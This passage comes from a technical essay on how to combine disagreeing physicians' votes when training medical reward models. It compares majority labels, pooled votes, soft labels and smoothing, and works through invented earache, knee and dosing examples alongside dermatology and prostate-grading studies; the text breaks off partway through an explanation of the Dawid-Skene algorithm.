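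Patients' outcomes would be a stronger check, but they are seldom available. Even for breast biopsies, Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that the expert panel's diagnoses predicted outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. Before discussion, all three experts agreed on only 75% of slides. A vote against such a panel is therefore weaker evidence of error than a bad outcome would be.

Outcomes can mislead as well. If physicians refer their sickest heart patients to cardiology, the referred patients may do worse even when referral was the right choice. Singh and colleagues call for statistical methods that compare similar patients, and warn that a model trained without them could confidently learn the wrong lesson. Most preference pairs have no outcomes at all, because no patient followed either answer, so the evidence has to come from trials of the recommended treatments. A trial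 can measure how much pain an antibiotic prevents and how often it causes a rash, but it can't determine what risk of a rash is worth accepting for one less day of pain.

### Ask whether each side is accepted practice

In the remaining disagreements, the physicians hold a stable view, have the relevant facts, and contradict neither guidelines nor outcomes. A developer still has to decide whether a small minority reflects a school of clinical thought or only the views of those few physicians. American courts have had to answer a similar question in malpractice cases, and Pennsylvania's have used a "two schools of thought" rule since 1922.

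The leading case is *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). According to Quimbee's case summary, a patient suffered a nerve injury after a surgeon used a tourniquet, and experts disagreed about whether its use was acceptable. The trial judge told the jury that support from "reputable and respected" experts was enough to clear the surgeon. The patient argued that the surgeon needed support from a considerable number of experts. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court combined the two standards, holding that where competent medical opinion is divided, a physician is not liable for following a treatment advocated by "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the field.

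*Gala v. Hamilton*, a 1998 decision by the same court available on FindLaw, quotes this rule and describes two earlier cases that suggest its limits. The court had accepted that there were two schools of thought on mammograms for women over fifty, because one professional body recommended them yearly and another "regularly". A lower court had rejected the defense for an oral surgeon who injected alcohol near a nerve, because his experts relied on old textbooks and had never used the method themselves.

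One objection is that the rule has no threshold, because the court declined to put a number on "considerable" and left the decision to juries. The court also set a low standard of proof, holding in *Gala* that expert testimony alone could establish a school. Two surgeons in that case had removed a tumor from a nerve in a patient's neck under local anesthesia, and nobody could find literature on which anesthetic to use. The dissenting judges wanted published support, arguing that a school is more than "a spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". The majority replied that this requirement would defeat the defense whenever there was no literature on the question.

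Counting supporters protects a popular mistake and excludes a better treatment that few physicians have adopted. Relying on reputation alone is no better, since one eminent surgeon could then count as a school of thought. The rule also exists to decide who pays for an injury, so a treatment can be good enough to protect a physician from liability and still be worse than the alternative. Passing this test is therefore a reason to keep a vote in the data, but not a reason to give both answers equal weight.

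The panel is too small to show that a considerable number of physicians agree. If two of five physicians choose antibiotics, the share among all comparable physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. It would be more informative to ask a larger group of physicians who treat the condition which plan they prefer and whether they would accept each plan from a competent colleague. If 40% prefer a plan and 95% accept it, the difference is legitimate. If hardly anyone beyond that 40% accepts it, the field has an unresolved dispute about whether the plan is safe or effective, and the developer should record the dispute instead of treating both plans as routine.

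### The earache case, test by test

The five physicians' responses to the first tests might look like this, with A for antibiotics today and B for waiting:

| Physician | First vote | Second reading | Told that no fluid is draining | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | Expects the earache to clear without antibiotics |
| 2 | B | A | A | Would rather treat early and accept the side effects |
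| 3 | B | B | B | Wants to spare the child side effects |
| 4 | A | A | B | Had pictured a draining ear |
| 5 | A | A | A | Her patients often can't see a doctor again within two days |

On the second reading, the majority changes to 3–2 for antibiotics. Physician 2 had clicked the wrong answer the first time, and a third reading confirms that she prefers antibiotics. When the developer adds that no fluid is draining from the ear, physician 4 switches and the count returns to the original 3–2 for waiting, though physicians 2 and 4 have both changed sides since the first reading.

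Physician 5's reason is about local resources, so the developer writes two versions of the question. If the family can easily see a doctor again, she also chooses to wait, and the vote is 4–1. If they can't, four of the five choose antibiotics. With a single label for the original question, one of these families would have gotten the wrong advice.

In the version with easy follow-up, only physician 2 still favors antibiotics. Her votes on settled questions about children are as accurate as her colleagues', so there is no reason to give her votes less weight. If the guideline permits both plans, and trials find that antibiotics shorten the pain for some children and cause side effects in others, neither the guideline nor the trials show that she is wrong.

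The developer then asks 20 other physicians who regularly treat children. Fourteen would wait and six would prescribe, but 18 would find it acceptable for a colleague to prescribe, and 19 would find it acceptable for a colleague to wait. The developer therefore keeps Physician 2's vote in the data, and the 14–6 split is a better estimate of how physicians divide than the panel's 4–1. If only she and one or two others had accepted the prescription, and the guideline had advised against it, the developer would have had good reason to count her vote as an error.

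## What majority voting and pooled votes each throw away

The case for majority voting is that a panel can be right more often than any one of its members. Suppose one of two answers is right and each physician picks it 80% of the time. Three physicians produce a correct majority if all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), which totals 89.6%. With five physicians, the figure is 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), is a good reason to use majority-vote labels when the dissenting votes are careless mistakes.

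Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that one answer is right, that each physician picks it more often than not, and that physicians make their errors independently. Medical votes can violate all three assumptions. If each physician is independently right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35.2% of the time with three physicians and 31.7% with five, so adding physicians makes the label less likely to be correct.

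Physicians who share the same training don't make errors independently. Suppose they all learned the same outdated rule, which gives the wrong answer to one question in ten, and each is independently right on 88.9% of the other questions. Each physician is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 89.0% of the time, compared with 94.2% if all their errors were independent. Larger panels can't exceed 90%. Keeping the individual votes wouldn't reveal the error either, because the physicians vote unanimously on the questions where the rule is wrong.

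When physicians disagree because their values differ, there may be no right answer. Suppose 60% of comparable physicians would wait before treating an earache. A random panel of five would have a majority for waiting 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 would have a majority for waiting about 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies the more common view more reliably, but that doesn't make the view right.

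It's often impossible to tell from the votes alone which of these situations a dataset is in. ClinAlign's three physicians split on 44.8% of pairs. They would split about that often if every pair had a right answer and each physician independently found it about 82% of the time. The majority would then be right on about 91% of pairs. But the split rate would be about the same if physicians all agreed on 40% of pairs and the profession were evenly divided on the other 60%. The label on that 60% would then depend on which three physicians the researchers happened to ask.

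### Disagreement from information the model never sees

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. All six possible causes of the earache split count as hidden context, from a misread age to the distance to the nearest doctor. If $z$ stands for the hidden context and $u(a, z)$ for the value of answer $a$ in that context, the vote split is

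$$P(a \succ b) = \text{share of contexts } z \text{ in which } u(a,z) > u(b,z)$$

with ties counted as half. A 60–40 split can therefore come from physicians who all hold firm views and have made no mistake. The Bradley-Terry model represents the same split as a score difference of 0.41, just as it would if every physician found the choice close and leaned slightly toward one answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which some labelers were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data did not show which instruction a labeler had followed. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 3.7% of prompts, while one trained on both kinds of labels did so for 25.1%. Dropping the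 helpfulness labels did not solve the problem, because the harmlessness-only model was no better than guessing at recognizing helpful answers. A medical dataset could have the same problem if some physicians judge accuracy and others judge how well an answer reassures the patient.

### Why pooled votes follow the Borda count

A developer can keep the vote split by pooling the votes, which means training on each one as a separate record. This works for one isolated pair of answers. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the best score difference is then the logarithm of the ratio of the majority's share to the minority's, so the scores favor the majority's answer and also reproduce the split.

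The difficulty starts when an answer appears in several pairs, because one score has to fit all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks the answers by Borda count. For $n$ answers to the same question:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b), \qquad r_a > r_b \iff \text{Borda}(a) > \text{Borda}(b)$$

The proof assumes that there are enough votes to know the true split on every pair, that each pair is equally likely to be drawn, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. It also requires the best scores to be finite, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

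To see why the theorem holds, consider what happens when training reaches the best possible fit. Changing an answer's score slightly no longer reduces the total penalty, and (leaving aside the penalty on large scores) this requires

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side gives the wins the model predicts for answer $a$, and the right side gives its actual wins. The model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel out for each answer. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it must also have the higher average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that applies voting theory to AI training, traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

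### Ten physicians and three treatments

In another invented example, ten physicians rank three treatments for a torn knee cartilage: an operation (A), physical therapy (B) and painkillers alone (C). Six rank them A, B, C. The other four object to operating and rank them B, C, A.

The majority prefers A to B by 6–4, A to C by 6–4, and B to C by 10–0. With majority-vote labels, A comes first, B second and C third. With pooled votes, the average win shares are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B comes first. Setting C's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, which lead to these predictions:

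| Comparison | Physicians' votes | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The two columns have the same average for every treatment, such as 60% for A. But the reward model predicts that 58% of physicians prefer physical therapy to an operation, when 60% chose the operation. Pooling therefore loses the split on the pair that matters most, even though it keeps every vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example with five people and three colors, in which three people like blue best but red wins the Borda count.

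If the developer removes C, A wins again by 6–4, even though no physician had ranked C first. If the developer keeps C and draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool of candidates, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins when it makes up less. A language model usually writes the candidates, so how often it generates C can determine which treatment the reward model scores highest.

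Language models also tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and each extra version of C helps B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It needs a measure of similarity, but a general-purpose measure might treat two long answers as near-duplicates when they differ only on whether to operate.

Physicians who understand the Borda count could also manipulate it. If the six who favor the operation falsely rank physical therapy last, its average score drops from 0.7 to 0.4 and the operation wins. The data would then favor painkillers over physical therapy by 6–4, although all ten physicians believe physical therapy is better. The risk is small when physicians don't know how a developer uses their votes, but bigger when a specialty has an interest in the result.

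The theorem's conditions never hold exactly in practice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires unrestricted scores, while a real reward model calculates all its scores with the same parameters. Adjusting those parameters to fit one pair of answers also changes the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, for a simple kind of reward model, researchers have constructed cases in which every voter prefers one answer and the model scores the other higher. These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The Borda count is therefore a guide to how pooled votes influence a reward model, but the model's actual rankings may differ.

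### When majority labels contradict one another

Taking the majority vote on each pair before training avoids the reversal between A and B. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The operation wins two contests, physical therapy wins one and painkillers win none. Xiao and colleagues recommend this method because an option that beats every other by a majority always ranks first.

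The cost is the same as in the earache case: the labels contain no trace of the four physicians who put the operation last.

Xiao and colleagues add that most datasets have at most one vote per pair, so the majority vote and the pooled votes are the same. This is true of the recorded labels, but a single vote between the operation and physical therapy would go to physical therapy four times in ten. Because a reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, single votes on thousands of similar knee questions would probably have much the same effect as pooled votes on one question.

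Majority labels can also form a cycle. Suppose three physicians rank the treatments as follows:

- Physician 1: A, B, C
- Physician 2: B, C, A
- Physician 3: C, A, B

Suppose three physicians each rank answers A, B and C consistently, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2–1. No set of scores can match all three majority labels, because A would have to score higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, scores can match the majority's choice on every pair only if there is no such cycle.

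A Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels gives all three treatments the same score. Training on the pooled votes gives the same result, because each treatment wins half of its votes overall. Both models predict a 50–50 split on every pair, even though two of the three physicians agreed each time.

Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three options and found cycles in about 6%. They also proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if there are at least three voters. But they assume that voters draw their rankings independently, either completely at random or from a model that limits how much better one answer can be than another. Physicians who all reject a dangerous answer aren't ranking at random, so cycles are more likely among several reasonable answers than between good and bad ones. Datasets with only two answers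 per question can't contain a cycle within a question.

Nash learning from human feedback has two language models compete to write the answer that physicians are predicted to prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. In the three-physician cycle, each treatment would end up with a one-third chance of being recommended. These equal chances reflect the cycle, but patients with the same injury would get different advice at random, without learning that physicians disagree. In the ten-physician example, the operation beats both alternatives, so the method would recommend the operation every time unless the developer also penalized drifting from the original model. The four dissenters would again have no influence if it did.

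### Options that no group strongly rejects

Halpern and colleagues interpret the Borda count as favoring the option that "no annotator subgroup strongly objects to" over one with narrower majority support. In the knee example, that option is physical therapy, which everyone ranks first or second. They also mention the standard criticism that the Borda count rewards bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly predicts that the way models learn from votes can make them drift toward "the safe average", even without safety training.

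Favoring widely accepted options is useful in medicine when the objections concern a real danger. The four physicians may have put the operation last because it could seriously harm patients with a common condition not mentioned in the question. There is good reason for a model to suggest physical therapy first if it has no information about whether the patient has that condition.

Pooling votes can be harmful when the physicians who object to a drug are wrong. If 40% of physicians rank an effective drug last because they learned to avoid it decades ago, pooled votes can put a less effective drug first, even though most physicians know it is worse.

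Pooling votes can also reward an answer that commits to nothing. Suppose the five physicians in the earache case also see a vague answer, "ear infections can be treated in different ways, so ask your doctor", and a clumsier version of it. All five rank the vague answer second and the clumsy one third. Three put waiting first and antibiotics last, and two do the reverse. The vague answer wins 40% of votes against waiting, 60% against antibiotics and 100% against its clumsier version, for an average of 67%. Waiting averages 60%, so pooled votes put the vague answer first, though no physician ranked it first. Without the clumsy version, the vague answer's average drops to 50% and waiting wins. Pooling can raise the average of a treatment plan halfway between two clinical schools in the same way.

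Rankings don't record how strongly a physician objects to an option. The four physicians who put the operation last may consider it dangerous or only slightly worse than painkillers. The Borda count depends on how many options they placed above it, and therefore on which options the developer included. Asking physicians whether they would accept each plan from a competent colleague measures the objection more directly.

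Majority votes have the same limitation. Suppose a question about a painkiller doesn't say whether the patient takes a blood thinner. Nine of ten physicians assume the patient doesn't, and prefer a short answer to one with a warning about bleeding. The tenth assumes the patient does, and prefers the warning. If the warning lowers the answer's value by one point in nine cases and raises it by 50 in the tenth, including it adds 4.1 points on average. But the vote is 9–1 against the warning, so both methods rank the short answer higher.

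Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. To detect where hidden context matters, they propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each answer. Developers can also collect more comparisons from each physician. Halpern and colleagues report that in some simple models, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly divided between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of voters and how common each is, but only if the dataset records which votes came from the same person.

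## Soft labels: training on the share of physicians who chose each answer

A soft label changes only the training target, which becomes 0.6 instead of 1 for the earache pair. The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula stay the same.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one answer is preferred over another, which developers can get from human raters or from an AI model's scores. A label of 0.7 in a public dataset may therefore mean that seven of ten people chose the answer or that one AI judge was fairly sure of it, and the label is evidence of what physicians think only if it comes from physicians' votes.

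### The score gap a soft label teaches

Let $q$ be the soft label and $d$ the score difference $r_B - r_A$. The cross-entropy loss adds up the penalties for both groups of physicians, in proportion to their size:

$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - q$, the predicted share minus the actual share. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero:

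$$\sigma(d) = q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 70% of physicians chose B, the best score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A 90% share gives 2.20 and an even split gives 0. For a unanimous vote, $q$ is 1 and the loss always falls as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, as it does with a majority-vote label.

The two kinds of label move the gap in opposite directions when it is already too wide. Suppose 70% of physicians chose B and the reward model has a gap of 3, which predicts 95%. With the majority-vote label, the slope is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training widens the gap. With the soft label, the slope is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so training narrows it. The soft-label loss for this pair never falls below 0.61, because no single prediction can match both groups of physicians, so a higher training loss doesn't mean a worse model.

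Training on every individual vote leads to the same place. If $k$ of $n$ physicians chose B, their separate penalties add up to

$$-k\log\sigma(d) - (n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) = n\,L(d), \qquad q = k/n$$

If every pair has the same number of votes, $n$, training on individual votes multiplies the soft-label loss by $n$, which doesn't move its minimum. Both methods therefore have the same best scores across the whole dataset, and both rank answers by Borda count when one answer appears in several pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on individual votes and, for comparison, on majority labels.

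Training on individual votes gives a pair with ten votes ten times the weight of a pair with one vote, while soft labels weight the two pairs equally. Some extra weight is reasonable, since ten votes carry more information. But projects often call in another physician only when the first two disagree, so training on individual votes gives contested pairs more weight than settled ones.

Even if the reward model learns the correct gap $d$ between answers A and B, the language model may still write the majority answer almost every time. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from it. The optimal probability of B is then $\sigma(d/\beta)$. If 60% of physicians chose B, $d$ is 0.41. With a $\beta$ of 1, the probability of B is also 60%, but with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it is 98%. Direct preference optimization with soft labels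 has the same optimum.

### What a small panel can show

The share in a small panel is a poor estimate of the share among all comparable physicians. One standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone votes. If $k$ of $n$ physicians chose an answer, the estimate becomes $(k+1)/(n+2)$, as if two more physicians had voted, one for each answer. This smoothing moves labels away from 0 and 1.

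| Votes | Raw share | Smoothed share | 95% interval | Gap from raw share | Gap from smoothed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 | none | 0.69 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | none | 1.39 |
| 8–2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 80–20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.35 |

A 2–1 vote can occur whether a large majority of all physicians favors the winning answer or the losing one. Even a 3–0 vote can occur when physicians overall are evenly divided.

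Suppose a developer wants to know whether 60% or 80% of physicians prefer an answer. If they collect five votes per pair and conclude 80% when at least four physicians choose the answer, they will be wrong for 34% of the pairs where the true share is 60% and 26% of those where it is 80%. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes more than 50 votes per pair. For ClinAlign's 7,034 pairs, that would be over 350,000 judgments instead of about 21,000.

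The right amount of smoothing depends on why physicians split. If all of ClinAlign's split votes came from independent mistakes, the best soft label for a 2–1 vote would be about 0.70. If they all came from pairs on which physicians overall are evenly divided, it would be 0.50. The uniform prior gives 0.60, between the two.

Smoothing can also do harm. A reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, so it already partly averages over many small panels. If 90% of physicians prefer the same kind of answer on a hundred similar questions, and three physicians vote on each, the raw labels average 0.90 and the smoothed labels average 0.74. The score gap the model learns from them drops from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing suits a model that fits each pair separately, but it distorts the scores of a model that learns from the pairs together. A developer can compare different amounts of smoothing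 by training on two of the three votes and measuring how well the model predicts the third.

Small panels also make a good model look worse than it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that squared error measured against a finite panel's shares is a biased estimate of the error against the whole population. If the true share is 70%, a model that predicts exactly 70% still has an average squared error of 0.07 against panels of three (0.7 × 0.3 / 3).

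Smoothing soft labels cannot separate mistakes from real disagreement. If physicians all agree but click the wrong answer 10% of the time, a large panel produces a soft label of 0.9, the same as if one physician in ten held a different view. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a study of general reward models, treats weak preferences mainly as error. It assumes that most labels are wrong in the 10% of pairs with the smallest average preference difference, and reports that reversing labels and using soft labels both reduce the harm from bad data. In physician data, the pairs with the weakest preferences probably include many open medical questions, and reversing those labels would replace the majority's view with the minority's.

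### From ranked diagnoses to a distribution

Physicians who name possible diagnoses instead of choosing between two answers produce ranked lists of different lengths, often with ties. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) worked with 16,225 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. At least three dermatologists gave each case a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the photographs, and the researchers mapped these to 419 conditions. The dermatologists also rated their confidence in each condition. Because these ratings aren't comparable between dermatologists, the researchers used them only to rank the conditions in each list.

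In one case, six dermatologists looked at photographs of the same growth:

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus | |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Melanocytic nevus, melanoma, bruising | |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic nevus |

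Inverse rank normalization turns these lists into a distribution. A condition gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and tied conditions share the points for their place. The method divides each condition's total by the sum of all points. Hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 2.83 of 8.67 points, or 33%. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets 2.33 points, or 27%. The usual evaluation keeps only the top condition, so it counts hemangioma as the correct answer, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

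The order of the top two conditions depends on how the dermatologists' lists are scored. Dermatologist 5, who named only melanoma, contributes 1 point, while dermatologist 1, who was less certain, contributes 1.83. If each dermatologist instead had one vote to divide among the conditions they listed, melanoma would lead 32% to 30%.

Either calculation requires knowing which dermatologist listed which diagnosis. SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs, combines three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without marking where each dermatologist's part begins. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reconstructs the separate lists from the confidence ratings. Each dermatologist's ratings run from high to low, so a rise in confidence suggests that the next dermatologist's list has begun. The method can miss a boundary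 when the first rating in the next list is no higher than the last rating in the previous one.

### Too few dermatologists, or a doubtful case?

An even distribution over diagnoses can mean that the case is ambiguous, but with so few dermatologists it can also result from which ones happened to be asked. Stutz and colleagues call these inherent uncertainty and annotation uncertainty. To separate them, they draw 1,000 plausible distributions for each case instead of calculating one.

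They do this in two ways. The simpler one takes draws from a Dirichlet distribution centered on the inverse-rank shares, with a reliability setting that controls how tightly the draws cluster. This extends the calculation behind the intervals in the small-panel table to more than two options. The other uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a dermatologist picks the first condition with probability proportional to its plausibility, then picks the second from the remaining conditions in the same way. With only two conditions, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

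Annotation uncertainty makes the draws differ from one another, while inherent uncertainty makes each draw more even. If thousands of dermatologists split 51 to 49 between two conditions, the draws would be almost identical, but each would still be nearly even. Stutz and colleagues measure annotation certainty as the share of draws in which the most common top condition ranks first. They acknowledge that this measure mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because the top condition changes more easily when a distribution is nearly even.

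Two dermatologists also reviewed some of the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to causes such as missing information and inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes. The "inherent" uncertainty therefore lies in the photographs and notes, and much of it is reducible because another photograph or a biopsy could settle many of these cases.

The reliability setting has no correct value, but one can interpret it as the number of annotators. The lowest value the researchers tried in the Dirichlet version was 10, though some cases had annotations from only three dermatologists, so the true annotation uncertainty for those cases may be larger than the results suggest.

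### What happens to measured accuracy

Annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the test cases. The usual evaluation typically overestimated a classifier's accuracy, which differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable draws.

In the case with six dermatologists, one classifier's three guesses were atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus, and another's were hemangioma, melanocytic nevus and melanoma. The usual evaluation counts both as correct. Across the Plackett-Luce draws, the first classifier's guesses included the top condition 70% of the time and the second's 100%. With the Dirichlet draws, the figures were 52% and 99%.

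Uncertain reference answers also lower the scores of human experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when certainty is low, an expert may score no better than someone guessing at random. If physicians split 55 to 45 between two answers, a physician from the same population matches the more common answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports results that fit this argument. When a panel of three dermatologists was unanimous, the reference diagnosis was among other dermatologists' top three in 91.5% of cases and among the AI's top three in 81.6%. When the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 61.6% and 63.0%. Someone who tested only on contested cases would conclude that the AI was as good as the dermatologists.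 In a second dataset, the gap narrowed from 23 percentage points to 11.

Stutz and colleagues trained all their classifiers on the inverse-rank distributions, so their study can't show whether soft labels train a better model than majority labels.

### Soft and majority labels in prostate cancer grading

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. Gleason patterns describe how abnormal prostate cancer tissue looks, from 3 (still gland-like) to 5 (least gland-like). Three pathologists marked areas on each of 1,015 tissue images and chose an explanation for each area, such as "poorly formed glands". Each explanation belongs to one Gleason pattern.

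The models predicted an explanation for every pixel. If two pathologists chose "poorly formed glands" and the third chose something else, the soft labels were 2/3 and 1/3, while the majority label was "poorly formed glands". Where all three disagreed, there was no majority, so the researchers had to leave those pixels, 13.6% of the tissue, out of majority-label training. They trained each model three times and tested it on images they had held back.

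The researchers scored the models against the pathologists' majority vote using the macro Dice score, which measures how well predicted and marked areas overlap, from 0 to 1, and weights every class equally. With cross-entropy loss, models trained on soft labels for the explanations scored 0.625 after their predictions were converted to Gleason patterns, while models trained on majority labels scored 0.168. Soft labels therefore made the models better even at predicting the majority vote.

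Soft labels had a much smaller advantage in the other comparisons. Majority labels did only slightly worse when the researchers scored the explanations themselves, and the two methods were about equal when the models trained directly on Gleason patterns. Mittmann and colleagues attribute this to higher agreement on the patterns, where 97.5% of the tissue had a majority label. But the pathologists had seen an existing grade for each area before choosing an explanation, which probably raised their agreement.

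The conversion from explanations to Gleason patterns may explain part of the large difference. The researchers calculated each pattern's probability by adding the probabilities of its explanations. Suppose a model gives benign tissue 40% and two explanations for pattern 4 get 35% and 25%. Benign tissue is the most likely single label, but pattern 4 has a higher total probability, 60%. A model trained on majority labels tends to put most of its probability on one label, so the other labels have a smaller combined total.

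The final models, though trained on soft labels, never ranked the rarest findings first. They gave these findings some probability, but a map of the most likely explanation for each pixel doesn't show them. One of these findings was comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a tumor, which matters for judging a patient's risk. For the four explanations with the least agreement, 88% to 95% of the marked pixels had been marked by only one pathologist.

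Preference pairs would probably benefit less than these images did. An odd number of physicians choosing between two answers always produces a majority, so the developer doesn't have to discard data to use majority labels, and there are no subcategories to add up. For a single pair, the soft label and the majority label also put the same answer first, so the benefit of the soft label is a more accurate score gap.

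### Why a 5–5 split is ambiguous

If ten physicians split 5–5, the soft label is 0.5 and the score gap is 0. The physicians may have found the answers equally good and chosen almost at random. Or five may be convinced that the child needs antibiotics today and the other five that she should not have them. Either answer will do in the first case, but in the second, half the panel would object to whichever answer the model gives. A third answer that asks about the child's symptoms might then be better than both.

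*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. It has no separate number for how strongly physicians disagree.

Developers can ask physicians how strongly they prefer an answer, for example with the options "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". If "much better" counts as 0.95 for the preferred answer and 0.05 for the other, five physicians who strongly prefer one answer and five who strongly prefer the other average 0.5, the same as ten physicians who find the answers equal. Developers should therefore store the strengths separately instead of averaging them into the soft label.

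Another option is to rate each answer on its own. Fang and colleagues add a coarse rating such as good, normal or bad to each answer, and prove that under their model this is enough to determine both the answer's average value and how much opinions of it vary. All ten physicians in the indifferent panel might rate both answers "good", while the divided panel would give each answer five ratings of "good" and five of "bad". However, none of the four datasets in their experiments was medical, and the ratings came from other reward models and AI judges, which can't show how strongly a physician objects.

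Physicians may also use the scale differently, as the dermatologists did with their confidence ratings, so what one physician calls "bad" another may call "normal". Asking physicians whether they would accept a colleague's plan gives replies that are easier to compare. In the earache example, nearly all of the 20 additional physicians would have accepted either plan, so their 14–6 split reflected only mild disagreement.

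Soft labels also discard who voted for what. Suppose ten physicians split 5–5 over antibiotics for an earache and again for a sore throat. The same five may favor antibiotics both times, which would suggest a shared school of clinical thought, or the two groups may have little overlap. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares, so we can't tell which happened even from a perfect set of soft labels.

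## Modeling each physician separately

If a dataset records which physician cast each vote, a developer can check whether the same five physicians favored antibiotics for both the earache and the sore throat. The developer can then estimate how often each physician is wrong and give the more accurate ones more influence over a single label, or train a model to predict each physician's judgments without assuming that anyone is wrong.

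### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each clinician's error rates from patient records for which nobody knew the true responses. Their EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between using the estimated true responses to calculate each clinician's error rates and using those error rates to re-estimate the true responses, until the results stop changing.

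In an invented example, three physicians check six model-written answers for dosing errors. The starting guess for each answer is the share of physicians who reported an error in it.

| Answer | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Starting probability of an error | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 91% |
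| 4 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 9% |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 9% |
| 6 | No | No | No | 0% | 6% |

The first step estimates how well each physician detects errors. The starting probabilities add up to 3 expected errors. Physician 1 said yes to answers 1, 2 and 3, which account for 2.33 of them, so her detection rate is 2.33/3, or 78%. Physician 2 has the same rate. Physician 3 said yes to answers 1, 4 and 5, which account for 1.67, so his rate is 56%. The algorithm also estimates how often each physician correctly says no, which in this table happens to equal that physician's detection rate.

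The second step uses the rates to update the probability of an error in each answer:

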